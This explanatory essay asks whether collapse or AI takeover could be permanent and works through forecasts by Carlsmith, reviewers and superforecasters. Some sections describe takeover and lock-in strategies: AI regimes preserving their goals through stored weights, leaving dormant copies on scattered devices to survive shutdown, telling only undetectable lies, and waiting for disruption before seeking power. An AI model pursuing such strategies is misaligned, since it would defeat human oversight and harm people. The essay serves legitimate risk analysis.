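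Fuel is a harder problem. Early industry relied on coal that was easy to reach, and people have already burned much of it. Farmers need phosphate rock for fertiliser, and miners take the best deposits of that first too. Survivors could make charcoal from wood and melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore. But if energy stayed expensive, the economy might grow no faster than the population, and people would remain too poor to invest in machines. A Happier World's video gives this as a further reason to stop burning coal now.

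The population might not recover either. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that people should not take rapid population growth for granted, and that technological progress depends on how many people there are to make discoveries. On this view, a few million people could live on Earth for a very long time without rebuilding modern science. One reply is that families who have many children will make up a growing share of each generation, so low birth rates should rise again. That seems right in the long run, but nobody knows how long it would take.

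Even if humanity would probably recover from one collapse, its chance of lasting recovery could be fairly poor, because a civilisation that recovered could collapse again. It would presumably rediscover nuclear weapons or dig up old ones, and it would have used more of the remaining fuel. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of recovering from each collapse. Its chance of recovering from five in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each collapse leaves fewer resources for the next recovery, the chance is lower.

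The researcher Haydn Belfield summarised his chapter on collapse and recovery in a comment on A Happier World's video. He considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely but does not rule it out, and he thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Survivors might rebuild every factory under a government much worse than today's. This would count as a successful recovery by the measures in the table above, or by any measure of technology, but under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition it might restore only a small part of the expected value lost in the collapse.

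Even human extinction might not leave the world without a civilisation for ever. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50 per cent, provided that most other mammals survived. If no other species did, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are taken as 50 per cent, there is a 25 per cent chance that human extinction would leave the region empty. The loss would still be permanent for humans, but anyone who cares about civilisation in general, rather than human power over it, has to judge how good the replacement would be.

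### The argument that AI rule would last

No human government has lasted forever. Rulers die and their heirs want different things, and governments make mistakes, face revolts and lose wars. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) could remove these causes of change.

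MacAskill retells the argument in the Forethought essay. Suppose one country or company dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI command of the armed forces and police, which by then are mostly machines. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same. An AI system that had seized power could take the same steps to preserve its own goals.

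Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, from many possible outcomes to only a few likely ones. On this definition, rulers who could change course but never will can still lock in the future, and MacAskill regards them as a central case. The same is true of AI systems that could return power to people at any moment but have no inclination to.

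The argument depends on AI systems passing on their goals unchanged. Copying a system's weights also copies whatever goals it has, so the same system could in principle still rule in 10,000 years. But a system that never learns will eventually face a world it does not understand, and learning may change a system's goals. MacAskill compares consulting a reloaded copy of the original system to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US constitution means. This works only if the original can tell what its much more capable successors are doing, and people already struggle to check AI systems that outperform them at a task. If an AI system took power against its makers' wishes, that would also show that training does not always produce the intended goals, a problem the system would have to solve for its own successors.

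Minds that can edit themselves raise the same difficulty. MacAskill expects that some people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences, and that a zealot might make a religious belief unshakeable. He also expects rulers to design the beings who come after them, so that the population sincerely supports the regime. A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of the same work, objected that self-modification and the design of new beings would make the world less stable. Both would certainly produce new kinds of mind faster than evolution does. Stability probably depends on whether someone can forbid people from experimenting with them.

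The lasting regime also has to correct errors, which is easy for stored data. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault at a particular place, independently of the others. If a system keeps three copies and uses the majority value, it gets the wrong value only when at least two copies are faulty at that place, which happens about 3 times in a million. With five copies, the figure is about 1 in 100 million. By regularly comparing and repairing the copies, the system could keep a file intact for as long as the machines last.

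Copying protects less against bad decisions, because every copy may agree on them. If the original misunderstands how its power grid behaves, a thousand perfect copies will too, and an attack that deceives one may deceive them all. Groups of human survivors are resilient because they differ from each other, an advantage identical copies lack. MacAskill argues that advanced AI would forecast far better than human governments do, so leaders would seldom lose power by accident. He also expects surprises to become rarer as society approaches technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered practically everything it ever will. This is plausible, but a regime would first have to survive a period of very rapid discovery, when surprises are most likely.

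Finally, lock-in requires that no outsider can overthrow the regime. A single dominant power would meet this condition most simply, but MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen without one. Rival powers could sign treaties that AI systems enforce on all of them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could take anything from anyone else. He suggests that star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. In the past, new weapons have always ended periods when defence had the advantage, as they did with castles and trenches. An end to invention would prevent this from happening again only if the last technologies invented favoured the defender.

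Holden Karnofsky used lock-in, the claim that societies could stay stable for billions of years, to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in one of the argument's weakest points and described his own main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The objections above make it hard to be confident that societies could stay stable for that long.

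Humans might never regain power even if no single AI regime were permanent. For example, AI systems with different goals could overthrow each other every century, so that no set of goals is locked in but power always passes to another AI system. Changing goals, mistakes and wars are reasons to doubt that any particular AI regime would be permanent, but they are reasons to expect human recovery only if they give people a chance to retake power that people are strong enough to use.

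### How a short hold on power could become a long one

An AI ruler could make its power permanent in stages, without starting with a plan to rule forever. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the speed a rocket needs to leave the Earth permanently.

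In a made-up example, the rulers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Multiplying their chances of survival, 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on without end, gives them about an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever, even though they were not secure at the start. If the chance of losing power instead stays at 10 per cent in every period, they are sure to lose it eventually. The outcome depends on whether the danger to the rulers keeps shrinking fast enough, which nobody can observe in advance.

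MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to lock in the future directly, and that it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. If he is right, the best chance to reverse AI rule might come in its first years, when it looks weakest and reversing it seems least urgent.

People could also lose power permanently without any AI system seizing it. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over a growing share of the work in the economy, culture and government, could be effectively irreversible. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did all this work, citizens would have less bargaining power and would find it harder to win back their lost roles. Unlike survivors of a collapse, they would face resistance from the companies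 and officials who gained from the arrangement, though the AI systems themselves might not resist.

The claim is only that the change would be "effectively" irreversible. Citizens might still have the vote, and armies might still obey elected governments, so a determined majority could in principle reverse it. That majority would have to notice what was happening, agree on a remedy and accept being poorer, at least for a while, than people in countries that kept using AI. These are obstacles to cooperation rather than physical barriers, and people have sometimes overcome such obstacles. The claim is therefore strongest for a late stage, when people could no longer feed or defend themselves without AI.

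### What could end AI rule

AI systems run on machines, and people know where most of them are. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need in order to operate worldwide: data centres, communication networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. For now, people build and repair nearly all of it. An AI ruler that depended on human electricians would have to keep them working by paying, persuading or threatening them, and they could strike or sabotage the equipment.

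This leverage lasts only until robots can mine, build and repair everything they need. An AI system that took power before then would be in a weak position, and a patient one might wait. People's chance of recovery therefore depends partly on the order in which technologies arrive. A takeover by the same very persuasive software might be much easier to reverse in a world with few robots than in one where robots already run the factories.

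Cutting off the infrastructure would not be enough either. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system could leave inactive copies of itself on many scattered devices and start again when people restored the power. People would have to find the copies before then, or rebuild with systems that could not run them. Some of the preparations he proposes to make recovery possible have the same purpose.

Researchers at RAND have begun to study how people might stop an AI system that was already out of control everywhere. Gruetzemacher cites three options from this work: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown, and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere would produce these pulses, which can damage electronics over a wide area. Specialised AI tools would do the least harm but require an AI that people can trust. An internet shutdown or the pulses would also damage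 the hospitals, farms and shops that people rely on, and the pulses could cause the kind of collapse that Rodriguez studied.

Rivalry among AI systems might help people too. Developers have built many systems, with different training and possibly different goals, and a system that stood to lose from another's takeover might warn people or help them resist. During a long struggle, AI factions might also offer people something in return for their support. But once robots did the work and AI systems did the planning, people might have little to offer an ally, and two AI powers could make peace by dividing the world between them. Rivalry is therefore more likely to stop a takeover early than to help people recover from a complete one.

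The case for recovery from AI rule seems strong at first and much weaker later. Physical dependence, human labour and unsettled rivalries all favour people in the early years, but an AI ruler could remove each of them over time. After a collapse, it is harder to say whether time helps. Survivors lose skills as the old generation dies, but the soil recovers, the population may grow, and nobody is working to make recovery impossible.

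### Prosperity without human power

A study that covers only extinction and collapse will miss cases where AI takes over and the economy keeps running. The Forecasting Research Institute counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if world output or population stayed extremely low for a million years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover would involve extinction or such a collapse. By default, he expects a takeover to leave a massively expanding economy and some humans alive. MacAskill similarly expects that AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own.

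Greenblatt gives several scenarios that such a definition would miss. In one, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while taking over, but leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth. The AI economy could become so large that this share would support a vast human population, much of it digital. In another, AI systems gain influence through an AI company and then a powerful country. At first, a massacre would turn their human allies against them, and by the time they no longer need allies, they are so secure that it would gain them nothing.

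In a third, nonviolent scenario, AI systems obtain legal rights, respect most property, and gradually earn most of the world's wealth by working. People might live well, and Greenblatt accepts that some would not think this outcome very bad. He still counts it as an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost nearly all of its long-run potential. In a darker version, AI systems keep people alive for their own purposes, such as gloating over them, and force them to do things they never agreed to.

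A population threshold can fail even when almost everyone dies. In one scenario, AI systems kill all but a few hundred thousand people, freeze some of the bodies, and later restore a human population with a moderate amount of resources. The population falls below a million but does not stay there for a million years, so the threshold is not met. The economy is larger than ever, but the AI systems still make every important decision.

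Greenblatt's objection has a large effect on risk estimates. Someone who shared his expectations and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI takeover at 40 per cent would report only 10 per cent if a researcher asked about extinction and collapse. The researcher might reasonably conclude that this person was much less worried than they were.

Greenblatt suggests asking instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He would also require that nobody had meant these systems to be humanity's successors, or that whoever chose them would have come to regret it because the systems were badly misaligned. Chosen successors, such as digital copies of human minds, would count as human. This test captures power much better than a test of output or population, but it shows only whether humanity has lost power at a given moment. AI systems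 could pass it for ten years and then lose a war to a human resistance. A forecaster interested in *permanent* disempowerment would still have to ask how long the systems would stay in control.

### Four answers to the same question

Four imaginary forecasters show how much views about recovery can affect an answer. All four see a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a collapse of civilisation and then stop working, and a separate 10 per cent chance that it will take power with civilisation intact. They differ only on how likely humanity is to recover from each outcome. An optimist about an outcome puts the chance of recovery at 90 per cent, and a pessimist puts it at 10 per cent.

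Forecasters' answers also depend on whether they think "permanent disempowerment" includes an unrecoverable collapse. Some might include it because survivors of such a collapse can no longer shape humanity's long-term future, while others might exclude it because nobody rules over the survivors. The table gives the answer on both readings and the answer to a question about collapse alone.

| Forecaster | Permanent disempowerment, including collapse | Permanent AI rule only | Unrecoverable collapse only |
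|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about both | 2 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Optimist about collapse, pessimist about AI rule | 10 per cent | 9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Pessimist about collapse, optimist about AI rule | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Pessimist about both | 18 per cent | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |

A forecaster who is optimistic about recovery from both collapse and AI rule probably finds Rodriguez's arithmetic persuasive and expects AI rulers to remain dependent on machines that people can switch off. This forecaster may call permanent disempowerment far-fetched while agreeing that a disaster is quite likely. A forecaster who is pessimistic about both expects coal to run out after a collapse and robots to guard the power stations under AI rule, and gives an estimate nine times as high.

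The two mixed forecasters give the same answer to the broadest question for opposite reasons. One thinks that survivors would rebuild after a collapse but that an intelligent opponent would never let people regain power. This seems the most natural combination for someone who accepts both MacAskill's account of collapse and the lock-in argument. The other doubts that a small population without cheap fuel could rebuild industry, but expects AI rulers to make mistakes or quarrel. A survey that reported only their two answers of 10 per cent would make them appear to agree. Yet they would want governments to spend money on very different things. The first might favour limits on automated weapons, for example, and the second stores of seed and technical manuals.

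If people can end AI rule only by destroying the world's electronics, they must cause a collapse to escape it. The forecaster who is pessimistic about collapse and optimistic about AI rule gives them just a 10 per cent chance of recovering from one. The 10 per cent chance of AI rule would then include 1 percentage point for cases in which it never ends and 8.1 points for cases in which people end it but never recover from the resulting collapse. With the 9 points from collapses that AI causes directly, the forecaster's answer rises from 10 per cent to about 18, the figure the table gives for someone who is pessimistic about both.

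## How the permanence condition changes a probability

The four imaginary forecasters agree about how likely a disaster is and differ only about recovery. Real forecasters can differ about both, and the two judgements multiply:

chance of a permanent loss = chance of any loss × chance that nobody ever reverses it

The last term is the chance of no recovery *given* that a loss has happened. The equation holds whatever anyone believes about AI, because every permanent loss is also a loss. If a forecaster broadens the definition to include trivial escapes, the chance of some loss rises towards 100 per cent, but the chance that nobody reverses it falls in proportion. For example, a forecaster who sees a 10 per cent chance of a serious loss, with even odds of recovery, puts the chance of a permanent loss at 5 per cent. Counting every small escape as well would not change that 5 per cent.

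### Two assessors who swap places

Suppose assessor A puts the chance of some loss of control at 40 per cent but is 99 per cent sure that people would reverse it. A's estimate for a permanent loss is then 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.4 per cent. Assessor B puts the chance of a loss at only 10 per cent and the chance of recovery at 50 per cent, so B's estimate for a permanent loss is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. Their beliefs stay the same, but A's estimate is four times B's in a survey that covers any loss, while B's is more than 12 times A's in one that covers only permanent losses.

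Under the wording of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, "either extremely costly or impossible", A and B must each estimate another number. Suppose A expects people to reverse 20 per cent of losses only at extreme cost, and B expects this of 10 per cent. A's figure is then 0.4 × (0.20 + 0.01), or 8.4 per cent, and B's is 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.50), or 6 per cent, so A is again slightly more worried than B.

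A's estimate of permanent loss is also very sensitive to small changes in A's confidence in recovery. If that confidence drops from 99 per cent to 98, the estimate doubles, and if it rises to 99.9, the estimate falls by nine tenths. Hardly anyone can tell 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent when judging an event that has never happened. For B, a change of one percentage point in confidence moves the estimate only from 5 per cent to 5.1 or 4.9.

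### When losses keep happening

If AI systems escape often, A's 99 per cent could mean either that people reverse 99 in every 100 losses or that there is a 99 per cent chance that they reverse them all. Suppose the first reading is right and there are 100 losses, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of reversal. The chance that people reverse them all is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one is permanent is about 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on the second reading.

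Independence is a strong assumption, though, and if it is wrong, the chance of a permanent loss could be lower or higher than 63 per cent. Recovery might always depend on one method, such as cutting the power to data centres, with a 99 per cent chance that the method works against every AI system. All 100 recoveries would then succeed or fail together, and the chance of a permanent loss would be only 1 per cent. People might also learn from each episode. If every recovery reduced the next chance of failure by a fiftieth, from 1 per cent to 0.98 per cent and so on, the chance of a permanent loss would be about 35 per cent. But AI systems may improve between episodes too. If the chance of failure grew by a fiftieth each time, the chance of a permanent loss would be about 96 per cent.

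A forecaster must also decide which episodes to include in the series. A coding agent that deletes a database has practically no chance of keeping control, so 1,000 such accidents add almost nothing to the risk of a permanent loss of control. Including them in an average recovery rate would make people look much better at stopping a serious takeover than the evidence supports.

### How long a loss has to last

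The equation depends on the meaning of "never", which not everyone agrees on. If AI systems have taken power and people have a constant 1 per cent chance of regaining it each year, the chance that the loss lasts at least *t* years is 0.99ᵗ. The right-hand column is based on a 10 per cent chance that the loss happens at all.

| The loss lasts at least | Chance once it has begun | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
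| 1 year | 99 per cent | 9.9 per cent |
| 10 years | 90 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 100 years | 37 per cent | 3.7 per cent |
| 1,000 years | 0.004 per cent | 0.0004 per cent |
| For ever | 0 | 0 |

Two forecasters could imagine AI rule in exactly the same way and still get different probabilities because they define "permanent" differently. The probability is 3.7 per cent if permanent means lasting a century, and about one in 230,000 if it means lasting a millennium.

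If the yearly chance of recovery is constant, however small, a strictly permanent loss has zero probability. Anyone who gives it a higher probability must think that the yearly chance might shrink towards zero, as in MacAskill's account of lock-in, or might be zero from the start. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that people can recover at the rate above and a 10 per cent chance that they can't recover at all. The loss then has a 43 per cent chance of outlasting a century and a 10 per cent chance of outlasting a millennium or any longer period. Over very long periods, the probability depends only on the chance that recovery is impossible, however fast people might otherwise recover.

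With the same numbers, 300 years of AI rule without a recovery would raise the chance that recovery was impossible from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives actual estimates of these factors. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the product of these probabilities.

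| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40 per cent | 20.8 per cent |
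| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65 per cent | 13.5 per cent |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent | 5.1 per cent |

Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of a very damaging loss of control is therefore 13.5 per cent, and his estimate for a permanent one is 5.4 per cent. The other 8.1 percentage points are failures that do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars without causing permanent disempowerment. The damage threshold excludes everything that happened in 2026, so the 13.5 per cent does not cover every loss of control. But the trillion dollars is a combined total, so a thousand failures that cost a billion dollars each would also reach it.

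The step from damage to disempowerment combines two questions, how far the power-seeking spreads and whether it lasts. Carlsmith's 60 per cent chance that the damage does not lead to disempowerment covers at least three outcomes. People might stop the systems. AI systems might take over everywhere and lose power two centuries later. Or people might have to share power with systems they can't remove, for instance because the systems have copied themselves so widely that removing them would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Carlsmith calls this last outcome dire and doubts that it would be stable, since the systems would still have reasons to seek more power. It would count as loss of control under the 2026 Report's definition but would not meet his disempowerment premise. His probability for loss of control in the Report's sense, among failures this large, should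 therefore lie between 5.4 and 13.5 per cent.

He chose 2070 partly so that many readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. By then, they could check whether the trillion dollars of damage had occurred, but nobody could observe whether the outcome was permanent.

An appendix compresses the argument into three premises, to which Carlsmith gives probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The product is again about 5 per cent. But the 20 per cent covers everything from the first misbehaviour of a deployed system to existential catastrophe, so readers can't work out how likely he thinks a recoverable loss is from this version, as they can from the full argument.

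### What his later figures leave open

Carlsmith was unsure of all these numbers. When he assigned low and high values to every premise, the total ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

The new total could reflect more worry about losses or less hope of recovery. Suppose Carlsmith had become certain that people would be able and eager to build such systems. That seems a much safer assumption in late 2026, when companies already sell agents that plan and act, than it did in 2021. The chance of a trillion-dollar failure would double to 26 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 9.9 per cent. He could instead reach 10 per cent by raising only the disempowerment premise,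 from 40 to 78 per cent. A damaging failure would then be no more likely than before, but people would be much less likely to recover from it.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species in double digits. This estimate has the same limitation and no deadline either.

The permanence condition can also be lost when other people report a figure. *Summary* (rileyharris, 2023), a digest of a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument, attaches "greater than 10%" to a list of events that ends with AI systems seeking power "perhaps to the point of completely disempowering humanity". The list omits "permanently", and "perhaps" makes even the disempowerment optional. Someone who read only the list could easily mistake the figure for the chance of a damaging failure, a chance Carlsmith had already put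 above 10 per cent in 2021.

### Why early failures might or might not lead to correction

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting that power. Some corrections would be trivial, such as a lab shutting down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet. His 40 per cent probability for the disempowerment premise depends mostly on whether people could correct much larger failures.

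One reason to think they could is that power is hard to get. A system that is better than the best humans at some tasks can't do everything physically possible. It would need computers, money, machines and probably human help, and some of these are difficult to obtain secretly. A factory for advanced chips, for example, costs billions of dollars. The system would also face the defences of its own time, including other AI systems that worked for people.

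Early failures could make later ones less likely. Weak systems are easier to stop and worse at judging when someone will catch them, so Carlsmith expects "warning shots", such as systems that lie or break out of contained environments. Several of the incidents of 2026 fit that description. A frightening enough failure could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans on some automated systems. People have held back from useful or profitable technologies before. The United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning. The two premises also describe outcomes of very different severity, since a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

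Carlsmith gives about as many reasons for doubt. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. Some developers will continue despite the warnings because they see less danger or want the profit, which pressures more careful developers to do the same. He compares this to climate change, where emissions kept rising even though a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Capabilities might also advance too fast for people to respond. Finally, mistakes may spread. A bridge collapse does limited damage, but an escaped virus gets harder to contain as it spreads, and Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking system would be more like the virus.

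Carlsmith warns that warning shots should become rarer as systems improve, even if no one has made them safer, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people will detect. A fall in incidents could therefore mean either that correction has worked or that the remaining misaligned systems are waiting. He adds that such systems might behave well for a long time after deployment and seek power only once other failures have disrupted society enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

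These arguments bear on whether losses are independent. If a loss led to recalls, laws and better defences, each recovery would make the next one easier. But one loss could also set off several more before people had dealt with the first, if other AI systems were waiting for a disaster before they acted. Which effect is stronger probably depends on speed, since legislatures need months or years to respond to a failure and another AI system might need only minutes.

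### How much reviewers disagree about recovery

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects their probabilities, along with those from later reviews. Eleven reviewers answered the question about permanent disempowerment. Their median was 50 per cent, close to Carlsmith's 40 per cent, but the answers ranged from well below 1 per cent to 95 per cent.

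For each of the ten people who gave a figure for all of the first five premises, the table shows the product of those figures, with Carlsmith's for comparison. The ten include Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about the point of no return, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI researchers Neel Nanda, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad.

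| Assessor | Over $1 trillion of damage | Chance that this leads to permanent disempowerment | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 47 per cent | 95 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Lifland | 39 per cent | 80 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Levinstein | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Nanda | 14 per cent | 64 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Carlsmith | 13.5 per cent | 40 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
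| Tarsney | 8.8 per cent | 50 per cent | 4.4 per cent |
| Aschenbrenner | 5.2 per cent | 20 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Anonymous software engineer | 3.6 per cent | 90 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| Wallace | 2.3 per cent | 75 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Garfinkel | 1.8 per cent | 30 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Thorstad | 0.005 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.00002 per cent |

Aschenbrenner thinks a trillion-dollar failure is more likely than the anonymous engineer does, but the engineer thinks permanent disempowerment is about three times as likely as Aschenbrenner does. Their order reverses between the two outcomes, as it did for A and B. Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy unless capabilities jumped suddenly or many systems deceived people at the same time over a long period.

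The engineer was optimistic that warning shots and feedback would prevent very damaging failures, and gave such failures only a 10 per cent chance even if the earlier premises were true. But the engineer put the chance of permanent disempowerment after such a failure at 90 per cent. These estimates are consistent, because if ordinary correction works well, any failure that gets past it must be unusually bad. Confidence in defences can therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance of recovery.

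Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that only a narrow range of AI capability would be enough to cause a very damaging failure but not enough to make it uncorrectable. If he is right, AI systems will pass through that range quickly, and a permanence condition will make little difference to the probability of a large loss. Someone who thinks the range is wide should expect many expensive but recoverable disasters before an uncorrectable one.

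### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, about the same premises. The superforecasters first answered alone, then argued on a shared platform and updated their answers. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares their median answers from May 2023 with his own.

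They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises, giving 80, 90 and 58 per cent. These multiply to 42 per cent, twice his 21 per cent. But they gave only 25 per cent to a trillion dollars of damage, 5 per cent to permanent disempowerment following that damage, and 40 per cent to the disempowerment being an existential catastrophe.

| Outcome by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (medians multiplied) |
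|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 13.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Permanent disempowerment | 5.4 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Existential catastrophe | 5.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

Superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agree on the probability of a large loss of control, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten when the loss must also be permanent. A newspaper could accurately report either that superforecasters broadly share Carlsmith's fears or that they largely dismiss them.

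The superforecasters' low figures need some caution, because when Good Judgment asked for the chance that all six premises were true, the median answer was 1 per cent, five times the product of the median answers for the individual premises. The product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three people estimate two premises. The first gives them 10 and 60 per cent, the second 60 and 10 per cent, and the third 10 and 10 per cent. The median for each premise is 10 per cent, so the product of the medians is 1 per cent. But two of the three people have a product of 6 per cent, so the median product is 6 per cent.

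Carlsmith also warns that long chains of premises may bias people towards low totals. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, or they may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. A permanence condition adds one more premise. Kokotajlo's answers for the six premises multiply to about 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent, and he raised the worry about bias himself. Part of the gap could also come from catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

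Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record as a guide to questions that would take decades to settle. He was least inclined to defer to them on whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which he regards as largely a matter of ethics. Disempowerment might not be a catastrophe if the AI systems built a good future, for instance because their goals were partly right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several things disempowerment could mean and argues that many could fall well short of existential catastrophe. How bad AI rule would be is therefore a separate source of disagreement that a permanence condition doesn't remove.

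## What surveys and forecasting studies show

Carlsmith and the superforecasters gave nearly the same probability for a very damaging loss of control, but their probabilities for a permanent one differed tenfold. Several other studies also asked about both permanent disasters and disasters that might end, so their results give some idea of how much a permanence condition matters. But the questions usually differ in other ways too, which makes the effect of permanence hard to isolate.

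### Sceptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. The other 11 were worried about AI and were either safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

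The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million for at least a million consecutive years. The researchers left out unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord includes, because they could not find a satisfactory test for it.

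These thresholds are extremely strict. A million years is several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and in that time a population of less than a million would probably either grow or die out, so the population clause covers little beyond extinction by 2100 except slower extinctions. A collapse in 2090 that led to the death of the last human in 2200 would count, because a population of zero also stays below a million. One sceptic realised this during the project and, partly for this reason, raised an estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The same person later worked out that world output below $1 trillion would probably mean about 85 per cent of people had died, and lowered the estimate to 0.2 per cent. Some of this change in the estimate came from reading the definition more carefully, with no change of mind about AI.

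By the end, the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The table compares these figures with the medians for other outcomes.

| AI causes | Sceptics | Concerned group | Concerned figure divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12 per cent | 20 per cent | 167 |
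| The deaths of over 60 per cent of humans within five years, before 2100 | 1 per cent | 32 per cent | 32 |
| Any of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6 per cent | 35 per cent | 4.6 |
| Any of the same six outcomes within 1,000 years | 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.3 |

The second question drops the first question's requirement that humanity never recover. The sceptics' median is about eight times as high on the second question (1 / 0.12), and the concerned group's is 1.6 times as high (32 / 20). If every existential catastrophe began with a mass death of this kind, these medians would imply that a mass death leads to extinction or unrecoverable collapse 12 per cent of the time for the sceptics and 62.5 per cent for the concerned group. On this assumption, the sceptics are more hopeful than the concerned group both that the disaster will not happen and that humanity would recover if it did.

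Participants' arguments fit this reading. Some sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people in remote places might survive or that society might respond successfully. A concerned participant, alias Riley, replied that an AI system willing to kill 60 per cent of people would probably not care about sparing the rest, and could gain resources and end resistance by killing them. Another, Vincent, expected early AI systems to destroy centres of human power to prevent retaliation. If AI systems would try to prevent recovery, a permanence condition should not lower the estimate much.

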